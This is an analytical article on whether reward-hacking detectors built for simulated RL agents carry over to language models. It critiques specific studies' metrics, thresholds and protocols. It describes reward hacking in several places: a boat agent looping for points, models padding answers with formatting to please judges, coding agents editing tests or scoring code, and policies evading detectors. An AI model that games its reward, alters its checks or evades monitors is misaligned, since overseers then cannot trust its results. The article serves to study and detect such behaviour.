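# Do reward-hacking diagnostics from reinforcement learning work on language models?

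## Reward hacking in simulated agents and in language models

Reward hacking happens when a system raises the score used to train it without doing more of what its designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for them, and learns to favor the actions that score higher. Many of the best-known examples come from video games and simulated robots. Developers now also use RL to train language models, with scores from human raters, other models or test programs. These models can also reward hack, for example by writing overlong or flattering answers, or code that passes its tests without solving the problem.

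RL researchers have built diagnostics for reward hacking. They track how the training score correlates with a better measure of success, check how far a system has drifted from a trusted version, or change the situation and see whether the score stays high. We need to define some terms before we can say which of these methods still work on language models.

### A boat that never finishes the race

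The standard example of reward hacking is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). At each moment the agent receives the state of the game and picks an action, such as turning the boat. It picks according to its *policy*, which gives each possible action a probability in every state. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to end. The agent collects *rewards* during the episode, and their sum is the episode's score. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score, in this case the game's own scoring code. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average score.

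Most people who play CoastRunners understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than any boat can score by completing the course normally.

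DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains the result as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal because the goal alone gives it too little to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards only the difference between the new position's value and the old one's. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, a boat that returns to its starting point then gains nothing overall. Points for targets don't cancel in this way, so the boat gains from every lap of the lagoon. DeepMind describes the shaping reward as if the experimenters had added it, but according to OpenAI the points were already part of the game and the experimenters used them unchanged.

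### Training a language model on preferences

A language model is a policy too. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is usually one answer to one prompt. But there is no game to supply a score, so developers have to build the evaluator themselves, and for most kinds of writing they build it from people's comparisons of answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). They fit it so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts the human choice, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

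P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

An answer two points ahead should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. RL then tunes the language model against these numbers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the quantity that training maximises as

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their probabilities differ, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

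Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The tuned policy still contains an implied reward, proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability for an answer and the reference policy's. When human comparisons cost too much, developers prompt another language model, called a *judge*, to compare or grade the answers.

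*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five judge models prefer an answer formatted in markdown, with headers and bullet points, to the same content in plain paragraphs. An impartial judge should call a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge chose markdown every time. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10.

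The judges' preference for markdown could be justified if formatting makes answers easier to read. Soumik checked this by having two human annotators judge 30 of the pairs. The annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With 60 human judgments, the margin of error is about twelve points either way, and more if the two annotators tend to agree. Chance could therefore explain the gap between the annotators and a judge at 73%, but almost certainly not the gap for a judge at 97%.

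Older evaluators also favor formatted answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that used a given format, removed only that format, and measured how often the formatted version won, using 200 pairs per format. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, bold text won 89.5% of the time and lists won 75.75%. With FsfairX, an open reward model, the rates were 95.5% and 68.5%. Human raters showed the same bias, though generally less strongly than GPT-4. In nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, the winning answers had more bold text and more lists.

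A judge's bias leads to reward hacking only when a policy trained against that judge moves toward the bias. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-it, ranking them with a reward model, and using DPO to train on the best and worst of each five. The model already used bold text and lists heavily before this training, and all four trained versions used them more. This included the version whose reward model had learned from data with every bold or list example removed, and which had only a mild lean toward bold (57.5%) and almost none toward lists (51%). A small amount of data can also create a stronger bias. When the team added list-favouring pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data, the reward model's win rate for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They attribute the policies' drift to the fact that a model can change its formatting far more easily than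 it can improve its content.

### One definition for both cases

Let J stand for the *proxy score*, the number that training or evaluation actually uses, and H for the *true score*, a measure of what the designers wanted, which is usually costly or only partly observable. For a policy π, J(π) and H(π) are averages over the episodes it produces. Reward hacking is then a move from a policy π₀ to a policy π₁ such that

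J(π₁) > J(π₀), without a matching rise from H(π₀) to H(π₁).

"Matching" is necessarily imprecise because J and H rarely share a unit. For example, nobody can convert 20 percent more points into finishing positions. The clear cases are those where H stays flat or falls.

For the boat, J is the points scored, and H is whether it finishes and how fast. The policy that circles the lagoon has a higher J and a much lower H than a policy that completes the course. For the padded answer, J is the judge's verdict or the reward model's score, and H is how well the answer serves the person who asked. The rewrite raises J but hardly changes H, because the content is the same apart from any difference in readability reflected in the annotators' 57%.

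Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition, under which optimising the proxy J must make the true score H fall. The boat meets this definition easily, but the padded answer meets it only if the bullet points leave the reader worse off. The looser definition is more useful for diagnostics, because a developer wants a warning when J climbs and H stalls, even if H has not fallen. Careful design cannot rule out reward hacking in general. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be safe from hacking only if one of them is constant.

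### Three settings

The evidence on diagnostics comes from three kinds of system, which differ in who or what can see H.

| Setting | What the system acts on | What computes J | Who could know H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated games and robots | The state of a simulator | A reward function in code | The designers, by reading the simulator's state |
| Language models scored by a judge or reward model | The text of an answer | The judge or reward model | A careful and competent reader |
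| Language models that act in software | Files, commands, sometimes the internet | Automatic checks, mostly test suites | A reviewer of the code and the log; in part, hidden tests |

In a simulator, H is easy to measure once someone has decided what it is. For example, a few lines of code can record whether a boat crossed the finish line. Deciding what H should be takes more work. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15 simulated environments. They asked five experts, three RL researchers and two industry practitioners, to propose a true objective for each environment, then had them rate the proposals over three rounds until at least 80% agreed. The chosen objectives included completing the game for the Atari titles and energy efficiency for the simulated robots. Both are sensible, but a different panel could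 have picked others.

No variable stores H for a written answer, so a person has to read the answer to determine it. If the question is medical or legal, the reader needs enough training to spot a mistake. H is therefore usually available late and only for a small sample of answers. The reward model combines accuracy, tone, safety and many other qualities into one number. Wang and colleagues note that very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then receive the same score.

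A language model that acts in software might receive a programming problem, edit files and run commands until the tests pass. A program computes J, much as in a simulator, but the policy may now be able to alter the evaluator, whereas the boat could only exploit the value of a target. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of programming problems in which a coding agent can easily write the expected outputs into its program or edit the test files. The US standards agency NIST cites an observation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, and often succeeded. To identify cheating, Gabor and colleagues used hidden tests, language-model judges and a detector for edited test files, and checked all of these against human review. The judges did very well on unambiguous cases, and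 the hidden tests added little.

Some training falls between these settings. When a model solves mathematics problems and a program checks the final answer, the model only writes text, but there is no judge. Wang and colleagues treat this as RL with verifiable rewards and point out that the reward ignores the reasoning, so a guessed answer with an invented derivation earns the same reward as an honest solution.

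### How to score a diagnostic

Diagnostics make mistakes of their own, and comparing them takes a few standard numbers. Shihab and colleagues had three experts label 2,156 episodes as hacked or clean, then ran a combination of six detectors over them. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the episodes. The study gives rates for the detectors' performance, and working back from those rates yields approximately these counts:

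| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked, according to the experts | 375 (true positives) | 84 (false negatives) | 459 |
| Clean, according to the experts | 103 (false positives) | 1,594 (true negatives) | 1,697 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 375 of 478 (0.78). *Recall* is the share of hacked episodes that set off an alarm, here 375 of 459 (0.82). *F1* combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), here 0.80, and is low if either is low. A detector that flagged every episode would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.35. Accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 79% of these episodes correctly.

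These numbers depend on the alarm threshold. Shihab and colleagues report that raising their detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increases precision to between 85% and 90% but lowers recall to between 65% and 70%. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids choosing a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of clean episodes flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random hacked episode gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The study reports an overall AUROC of 0.808 in its results but 0.863 in the caption to its curves. Plotting the counts above as a single point and joining it to the two ends of the curve with straight lines already gives about 0.88. Different ways of averaging might explain these differences, but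 the study's precision and recall figures are safer to use.

All of this requires labeled episodes. The team had no labels for another 13,091 episodes, so they counted an episode as hacked when at least three of the six detectors agreed. They rightly excluded these episodes from the performance figures, since the detectors would otherwise have been scored against their own output.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose this detector kept the same recall and false-alarm rate (103 of 1,697 clean episodes, about 6%), but hacking occurred in 2% of episodes instead of 21%. Among 10,000 episodes, it would catch about 163 of the 200 hacked ones and raise about 595 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 78% to about 22%. Precision measured in simulated games is therefore of little use for predicting precision on language models unless the hacking rate in both is known.

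## What it means for a diagnostic to transfer

A change in the hacking rate is only one of the things that can go wrong when a detector moves from simulated games to language models. The detector may need data that nobody collects for text, or its alarm may sit at a level that suits game points but not a judge's grades. "It transfers" is too vague to test. At least five things can carry over, and a detector can keep the early ones on this list while losing the later ones:

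1. The idea, meaning the reason to expect a visible sign when a policy hacks its reward.
2. The formula that turns data into a suspicion score.
3. The inputs that the formula needs.
4. The alarm threshold, meaning the suspicion score that sets off a warning.
5. The error rates (precision and recall) at that threshold.

### An alarm that can never go off

One of the six detectors that Shihab and colleagues built for simulated environments looks for scores that are too good to be true. Agents sometimes find a bug in a simulator, and a bug can pay far more than honest play. The detector takes the scores of normal episodes and finds the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter. It raises an alarm for any score above

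Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

or equally far below Q₁. If the middle half of episodes score between 400 and 500 points, the upper limit is 800, and an agent that glitches its way to 2,000 sets off the alarm. On the expert-labeled episodes this detector had a precision of 75.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

Now suppose a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the middle half of the answers get grades between 6 and 8. The upper limit is 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 and the lower limit is 6 − 3 × 2 = 0. No grade can fall outside these limits, even if an answer completely fools the judge, so recall is zero.

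The idea still makes sense here, because an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge should score unusually well. The formula runs without an error, its input is still a list of scores, and the multiplier is still 3, but the error rates are completely different. Cutting the multiplier to 0.5 would lower the upper limit to 9, but then the detector would flag every honest answer that earned a 10.

Psychologists study the same problem under the name measurement invariance. A depression questionnaire may measure depression in two countries but need a different cut-off in each, because people in one report symptoms more readily. Even with a good translation, researchers have to find the new cut-off by giving the questionnaire to people in the second country whom doctors have already diagnosed. Similarly, setting the cut-off for a reward-hacking diagnostic in a new domain requires labeled cases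 from that domain.

### One study of both domains

The published conclusion on transfer comes from *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, July 2026), a conference paper by the three researchers who built the six detectors. They propose the Evaluator Stress Test (EST), which changes an answer's formatting or its content and compares how far each change moves the evaluator's score.

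The RL half of the study uses the 15 environments from the team's earlier work: five Atari games, four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a simulated body learns to move, three grid mazes, and three environments that the team designed to provoke reward hacking. The team trained agents in each environment with five RL algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination. The labels are the expert verdicts on the same 2,156 episodes.

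For language models, the team chose four tasks: summarizing, following instructions, handling requests that may call for a refusal, and writing long answers with citations. They tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) with either DPO or RLHF, and used either GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions. Human annotators labeled 1,200 answers, 300 for each task.

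The share of gamed answers ran from 14.1% to 22.4% across the conditions, with a mean of about 18%. This is close to the 21.3% in the RL episodes, so a difference in the hacking rate can't explain much of any difference in precision here. But if the team spread its labels evenly, each condition has only 37 or 38 labeled answers, of which about seven are gamed. One missed case would then change recall by about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it to three decimal places.

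The overall figures for language models are also less certain than they look. Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall in their abstract, but those numbers exactly match just one of the 32 conditions, summarization by the smaller model with DPO and GPT-4 as judge. They report 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full detector when they compare it with its parts on all 1,200 answers.

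Elsewhere the paper attributes the lower pair of numbers to an alarm threshold of 0.5 and the higher pair to a threshold of 0.6. That is impossible on the same set of answers, because raising a threshold removes alarms and so can't increase recall. The lower pair is safer to use because it covers all the labeled answers. It gives an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.800 for RL.

### The 90% rule and the five verdicts

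Akter and colleagues count a component as transferring if it achieves at least 90% of in-domain performance without modification. They then give verdicts on five components:

| Component | In RL | In language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation tracking | Proxy reward against true reward | Judge's scores against human scores | Direct |
| Perturbation design | Changes to physics and state | Changes to format and content | Adapted |
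| Timing of hacking | Episodes 200–800 | Checkpoints 3–7 | Similar |
| Validity audits | Limits on the physics | Tests of whether the meaning survived | Adapted |
| Ensemble voting | Six detectors | Three detectors | Direct |

The rule is a good one because it is based on error rates, which are what a user cares about. Applying it requires fixing a detector's settings on RL data, running it unchanged on labeled answers from language models, and dividing the result by what the same detector achieves after tuning on such answers. The paper gives no such ratio for any of the five components.

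Correlation tracking comes closest to matching its RL performance on language models. Its AUROC is 0.821 in RL and 0.798 on language models, or 97% as high. This ratio slightly overstates how well the method transfers, because random guessing scores 0.5 in both domains and would get a ratio of 100%. Counting only the part of each score above 0.5, correlation tracking keeps 93% of its performance, which still counts as transferring.

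The tracker fails on F1, scoring 0.811 in RL and 0.694 on language models, or 86% of its RL score. A detector can pass on AUROC and fail on F1 if its ranking of suspicious cases carries over but its threshold for raising an alarm doesn't. Neither ratio is quite fair, because the RL figures cover only the type of hacking the tracker was meant to catch, while the language-model F1 covers gaming of every type. Both ratios also divide by the tracker's performance in RL, when under the rule they should divide by its performance after tuning on language models.

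It is also doubtful that the diagnostic transfers "without modification". The RL tracker raises an alarm when correlation drops by a fixed amount, whereas the protocol for language models uses a limit calibrated on each run's first checkpoints. Only the idea and the formula clearly carry over. That's still useful to someone designing a monitor, but it's a weaker claim than the one the 90% rule defines.

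### The missing perturbation test

The study's conclusion that perturbations need adapting is hard to dispute on engineering grounds, because a summary has no gravity to lower and a walking robot has no text to format with bullet points. But the study has results only from perturbing text, and one would expect it to include results from perturbing simulators too.

The preprint's history explains why. The record for Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, lists versions dated 8 July 2025 and 4 January 2026. The July version is the purely RL study that introduced the six detectors, and its abstract reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for them. The January version has a new title and a new abstract, which attributes the same two percentages, on the same 2,156 episodes, to EST, as does the conference paper.

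The six detectors work as follows:

- The specification-gaming detector compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its value in normal episodes.
- The reward-tampering detector looks for outliers in ten statistics of the reward stream, such as its variance and its sudden jumps.
- The proxy-optimization detector is the correlation tracker.
- The objective-misalignment detector learns which sequences of three actions are common in normal play, and flags episodes full of improbable ones.
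- The exploitation detector applies the score limits described above.
- The wireheading detector checks whether anything has altered or accessed the code that computes the reward.

All six detectors examine an episode as it happened. None changes the environment to see whether the score holds up, as a stress test would. In the appendices to the 2026 paper, Akter and colleagues list the same six detectors with the same precision, recall and F1 for each. They also remove the detectors one at a time to see what each contributes, and none of these detectors is a perturbation test. The 54.6% reduction in RL hacking mentioned in the 2026 abstract also appears in the July 2025 version, where it came from changes to rewards and training.

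So the RL figures are evidence for a set of passive monitors. They can't show that EST works in RL or how much a perturbation test must be adapted between domains, because there was no RL perturbation test.

In the 2026 appendices, the team ran its detectors on a replication of the CoastRunners boat's endless laps. The specification-gaming detector flagged the laps with a confidence of 0.89 by comparing checkpoints collected against progress toward finishing the race. This is encouraging as a check on the RL tools, but the detector used the true score, which someone monitoring a language model usually doesn't have.

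### From one game to another

Akter and colleagues tested whether these detectors transfer from one kind of game to another, which is a question to settle before asking whether they transfer from games to text. They tuned the detectors on one category of environment and ran them on another with no further adjustment, the kind of experiment the 90% rule requires. They report the F1 scores, and the last column below divides each by the score of detectors tuned on the category under test.

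| Tuned on | Tested on | F1 | F1 if tuned on the test category | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | MuJoCo | 0.68 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Atari | GridWorld | 0.71 | 0.81 | 88% |
| MuJoCo | Atari | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| MuJoCo | GridWorld | 0.69 | 0.81 | 85% |
| GridWorld | Atari | 0.72 | 0.82 | 88% |
| GridWorld | MuJoCo | 0.66 | 0.79 | 84% |

All six fall below 90%, so by the study's own rule, the RL detectors as a group don't transfer even between simulators. The paper describes the loss as 10 to 15 F1 points and calls the generalization "partial but meaningful". That seems fair for most of the pairs, although the loss from MuJoCo to Atari is 18 points.

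Individual detectors differed widely from the average. The two that compare proxy with true reward (the ratio and the correlation) lost only 8 to 12% in these moves. The exploitation detector lost 22%, because its limits depend on each environment's normal scores and each physics engine's bugs. This supports the view that correlation tracking is the most portable tool. But a loss of 8 to 12% leaves 88 to 92%, a range that extends below the pass mark, even though these moves were much easier than a move to text, with a simulator supplying the true score at every step.

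Transfer works much better within language models. Detectors tuned on one of the four tasks and tested on another kept at least 97% of their original F1, and so did detectors tuned on one judge and tested on the other. Thresholds set on the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave a mean F1 of 0.732 on that model and, without adjustment, 0.775 on the larger Llama, 0.741 on Mistral-7B and 0.727 on Qwen-2-7B. Akter and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because models trained against the same judge face the same weaknesses in it, whatever their architecture. If that is right, a new evaluator should hurt a detector's performance more than a new model would, and a game's scoring code is a very different evaluator from GPT-4.

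These figures call for caution. In the cross-judge comparison, home-ground F1 is 0.734 for both judges, but in the results for the 32 conditions, every GPT-4 condition scores 0.022 to 0.031 higher than its Llama counterpart. The two sets of numbers can't both describe the same detector on the same answers.

The team also suggests a way to use a detector in a new domain without calibration data. The detector flags any answer whose EST score is above the 90th percentile of recent scores. Using this rule instead of a fixed threshold lowered F1 by less than one point on the language tasks. The threshold adjusts automatically to a new domain, but the error rates don't carry over, because in a steady run the rule flags about a tenth of all answers regardless of how many are gamed. In a domain where 2% are gamed, at most one alarm in five could be correct.

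### Comparing episodes with checkpoints

The third verdict is that hacking appears at a "similar" time in both domains, in the middle of training. The ranges given are episodes 200 to 800 for RL and checkpoints 3 to 7 for language models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, and developers choose how often to save one. Checkpoints 3 to 7 are therefore in the middle of a run with ten checkpoints but near the beginning of a run with a hundred. Comparing the two domains requires a common scale, such as the fraction of training completed or the distance the policy has moved from its starting point.

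As evidence for the similarity, the paper states that 67% of cases have a gradual onset. The same figure appears in the July 2025 version, which included no language models and where Shihab and colleagues classed 67% of RL cases as gradual, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent. In their results, timing also depended on the training algorithm, so RL has no single time course for language models to resemble. A3C, which explores aggressively, produced sudden onsets in 34% of cases, and the more cautious SAC produced gradual ones in 78%.

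The RL data may be too sparse for such fine distinctions. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten seeds make 750 training runs, but the full dataset holds only 15,247 episodes, or about 20 per run. Since hacking supposedly begins between episodes 200 and 800, those 20 must be a small sample of each run. The team defines a sudden onset as one that takes 10 to 20 episodes, and detecting it would require recording nearly every episode around the onset.

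The monitoring protocol for language models has a related problem. It uses checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms before checkpoint 6, yet alarms are also reported at checkpoints 3 and 4. If gaming begins at checkpoint 3, more than half of the calibration period may already contain it, and the monitor would then learn a baseline that includes some gaming as normal behavior.

The comparison of early warnings has the same problem with units. Akter and colleagues report that warnings came an average of 3.0 checkpoints before quality declined for language models and 2.1 for RL. The 2025 version instead measured how long detection took after hacking began, which was 12.3 episodes in the main study. An alarm can come after hacking begins and still come before quality declines, so the two measures don't contradict each other. But a checkpoint isn't a fixed number of episodes, so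 we can learn little from how close 2.1 is to 3.0.

### Six detectors become three

Ensemble voting also gets the verdict "direct". In RL, six detectors vote, and the system weights each vote by the detector's confidence and past accuracy. On language models, the three detectors are EST, a check on the validity of the model's reasoning, and correlation tracking, which is the only one also used in RL.

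The advice that transfers here is to combine several detectors that make different mistakes, which the study supports in both domains. Removing any one of the six RL detectors lowers F1 by 0.4 to 4.2 points. The two largest drops come from removing the ratio detector and the correlation tracker, the two that need the true score. On language models, removing EST lowers F1 by 4.0 points, removing correlation tracking by 2.8, and removing the reasoning check by 2.0.

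The ensemble itself has to be rebuilt for a new domain. It weights each detector's vote by past accuracy, so new detectors need new labels before their weights can be set. Simple counting rules don't carry over either. The RL team required three votes out of six for its unlabeled episodes, and the same rule would require a unanimous vote in an ensemble of three detectors.

As further evidence, Akter and colleagues report that ensembles keep a precision above 78% in both domains when the policy knows about the detectors and tries to evade them. The evasion tests in their appendices all involve language models and judges. In those tests, the full ensemble reached 78.1%, higher than the 74.2% they report without evasion, probably because this ensemble had an extra judge prompted to resist gaming. The matching RL figure seems to be the familiar 78.4%, which comes from episodes in which no agent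 was trying to evade detection.

Wang and colleagues are much less hopeful about RL's passive monitors. In their survey, they call classical anomaly detection, which relies on how often an agent visits each state or on fixed constraints, "inherently insufficient" for modern language models, since the hacking no longer shows on the surface. They also list EST among the methods suited to surface features such as formatting and length. They base their case against classical detection on how exploits have changed, and neither they nor anyone else in this exchange has measured how well the old detectors work on language models.

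### An experiment that would settle it

Correlation tracking is the obvious diagnostic to test first because it has the strongest case for direct transfer. Researchers would use RL episodes to fix all the tracker's settings, including its window and alarm threshold, and publish them before looking at any text. They would then collect labeled outputs from language models in training, with separate runs for tuning and testing. On the same test runs, they would compare one copy of the tracker that kept its RL settings with another tuned on the language data. They would then apply the 90% rule to the ratio of the two F1 scores.

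Testing both copies of the tracker on the same data matters because label noise then affects both. The 2026 paper attributes the gap in F1 between RL and language models to noisier human labels. That may be true, but weaker detection would produce the same gap, and a comparison across domains can't separate the two explanations.

The ratio also needs a minimum level of performance, since a diagnostic that is useless both before and after tuning keeps 100% of its performance. The test also needs more labels than the existing study has. Among 1,200 answers, about 215 would be gamed, so a recall of 75% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. That sample could reveal a collapse in recall, but it would be hard to tell whether a diagnostic was just above or just below the threshold.

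Perturbation tests still lack results from RL. To get them, researchers would have to perturb the simulators, rerun the trained agents, and compare the alarms with expert labels. In CoastRunners, for example, they could stop the targets from reappearing, which would take few points from a boat that races the course but nearly all of them from a boat that circles the lagoon. If such a test caught hacking that the six passive detectors missed, its settings and error rates could be compared with those of perturbation tests on text.

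Other teams can't yet repeat the language half exactly because Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) did not publish the full instructions for their annotators, as they state in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the disclosure form that accompanies their paper. New annotators might draw the line between gaming and ordinary good formatting differently, which would change every error rate.

Wang and colleagues doubt that detection can ever have a standard benchmark, because exploits differ so much. A bias toward long answers, for example, leaves traces in different places from an agent's tampering with its unit tests. This variety also makes a single F1 for each domain misleading, since the score depends on the mix of hacks. If the RL episodes are mostly blatant loops and the language model's answers are mostly subtle padding, a detector's F1 will drop even if it catches each type of hack just as well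 in both domains. Results would have to be reported separately for each type, with enough labeled cases of each to compare.

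## Tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores

When a proxy score works, good outputs get high scores and bad outputs get low ones. Reward hacking breaks this pattern, because training favors outputs that score well whether or not they are good. Tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores can detect this without depending on how the hack works, so the same procedure can be used on a boat-racing game or a summarization task. It needs a true score for at least a sample of the outputs.

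### From paired scores to an alarm

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each output i, record the proxy score Jᵢ and the true score Hᵢ.
2. Group the pairs into a window, such as the last 50 timesteps of a game or all the answers sampled at one checkpoint.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation r between the two scores in that window.
4. Take a baseline correlation from early in training, before hacking is likely.
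5. Raise an alarm when the current correlation falls below the baseline by more than a set limit.

The correlation in step 3 is

r = Σ(Jᵢ − J̄)(Hᵢ − H̄) / √[Σ(Jᵢ − J̄)² × Σ(Hᵢ − H̄)²]

where J̄ and H̄ are the means in the window. An output adds to the numerator if its two scores are on the same side of their means, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. The result is 1 when the pairs lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. The denominator removes the units, so a developer can compare points with laps completed without converting one into the other.

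If either score is constant throughout the window, the correlation's denominator is zero, so the correlation is undefined. This can happen in a simulator, where an objective such as finishing the race may stay at zero for thousands of timesteps. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), a study of how to evaluate translation metrics, assigns a correlation of 0 when all of a metric's score differences are constant. That is sensible for ranking metrics, but in a tracker a zero would look like a total collapse and set off the alarm, so a tracker should record a missing value instead.

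### The simulator version and the text version

Akter, Shihab and Sharma's 2026 study, which concluded that correlation tracking transfers directly, used these settings:

| | RL | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Proxy and true reward at each timestep | Judge's and human scores for sampled answers |
| Window | 50 timesteps | 50 checkpoints |
| Baseline | Fitted to early training | Checkpoints 1–5 |
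| Alarm | Drop above 0.5 | Drop above the calibration mean plus two standard deviations |
| AUROC | 0.821 | 0.798 |

For RL, Shihab and colleagues fitted the baseline with robust regression, which gives little weight to outliers. They chose the 0.5 limit by cross-validation, repeatedly tuning on part of the expert-labeled episodes and checking on the rest. On the type of hacking it was meant to catch, the tracker had 78.9% precision and 83.4% recall.

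Another difference is that the tracker can flag a single episode in RL but can only describe a whole checkpoint on language models. An RL episode can contain many windows of 50 timesteps, so the tracker can compute correlations within each episode, and an expert's label for that episode can confirm or refute the alarm. A single written answer has only one judge's score and one human score, and a correlation can't be computed from one pair.

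Akter and colleagues report the tracker's precision and recall on 1,200 individually labeled answers, but they don't explain how they used a checkpoint's correlation to classify each answer. They must have used some further rule for scoring single answers, which the RL version didn't need, because flagging every answer from the alarm onward would have given much lower precision. With ten equally sampled checkpoints and an alarm at the fourth, that method would flag 70% of the answers. Only about 18% of answers were gamed, so its precision could be no higher than 26%, but they report 68.1%.

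The source of the language-model figures is also in doubt. The precision of 68.1%, recall of 70.8% and F1 of 0.694 listed for correlation tracking are identical to those of the full ensemble with EST removed. That ensemble still includes the check on the model's reasoning, so the tracker alone may do worse. The AUROC of 0.798 appears without a curve or a margin of error, and it matches, to three decimal places, the AUROC of the RL detector that looks for improbable sequences of actions. The match could be a coincidence, since the six RL detectors all score between 0.763 and 0.847, but it's a good reason to want the underlying data.

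### A fall from 0.84 to 0.61

The most detailed results come from summarization. The team trained models with DPO against a fixed judge and measured the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores at ten checkpoints. From the first checkpoint to the last, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. The tracker raised an alarm at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4, after a drop of 0.15, and at checkpoint 3 for Llama, after a drop of 0.12.

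With its RL settings carried over "without modification", the tracker would not have raised an alarm on either run, giving it a recall of zero. The correlation fell by a total of 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.21 for Llama, less than half of the 0.5 drop that the RL version requires. Shihab and colleagues also tried limits from 0.3 to 0.7 in their simulators, but even a limit of 0.3 would have missed both drops.

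A limit of 0.5 can be too high in simulators as well. Akter and colleagues describe a simulated recommendation system that drifted toward clickbait. The experts recognized the manipulation, but the correlation between proxy and true reward had fallen only to 0.76, a drop of at most 0.24. Akter and colleagues also advise developers to tune the correlation limit first in a new environment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of direct transfer.

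A plausible reason for the different limits is that rewards at neighboring timesteps resemble each other. Fifty timesteps therefore contain much less information than 50 independent outputs, so the correlation fluctuates a lot, and a high limit prevents constant false alarms. Separately sampled answers don't have this problem, so a smaller drop can be meaningful if there are enough answers.

### Calibration and the three-checkpoint lead

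The rule for language models adapts to each run, which is better than copying a number from a simulator. But its window of 50 checkpoints would never fill in a run with only ten. The 50 was probably carried over from the RL version, where it counted timesteps. If the window instead held every checkpoint so far, early honest answers would dilute the later ones. A steady fall in the correlation from 0.84 to 0.61 would look like a fall to roughly 0.73, a drop of only 0.11 or 0.12.

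Five calibration checkpoints are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the noise were normally distributed and the mean and standard deviation were known, a harmless checkpoint would exceed the limit about 2% of the time. Estimating both from five values raises that to about 7%, so the chance of at least one false alarm over the five remaining checkpoints could be as high as 31%.

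The reported alarms came before checkpoint 6, which the protocol does not allow, and this weakens the claim of early warning. Akter and colleagues measure the lead from the alarm until the human win rate falls below 50%, and report a median of three checkpoints, with the middle half of cases between two and four. If the GPT-4 run had the median lead, its quality declined at checkpoint 7, and an alarm delayed until checkpoint 6 would have given one checkpoint's warning. With the same lead, the Llama run declined at checkpoint 6, so a delayed alarm would have given no warning.

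The paper reports a human win rate of 52.1% for training without any countermeasures, which is above the 50% line. If this is an average over finished runs, some of them probably never declined below that line, so a lead time can't be computed for those runs.

### How many human scores an alarm needs

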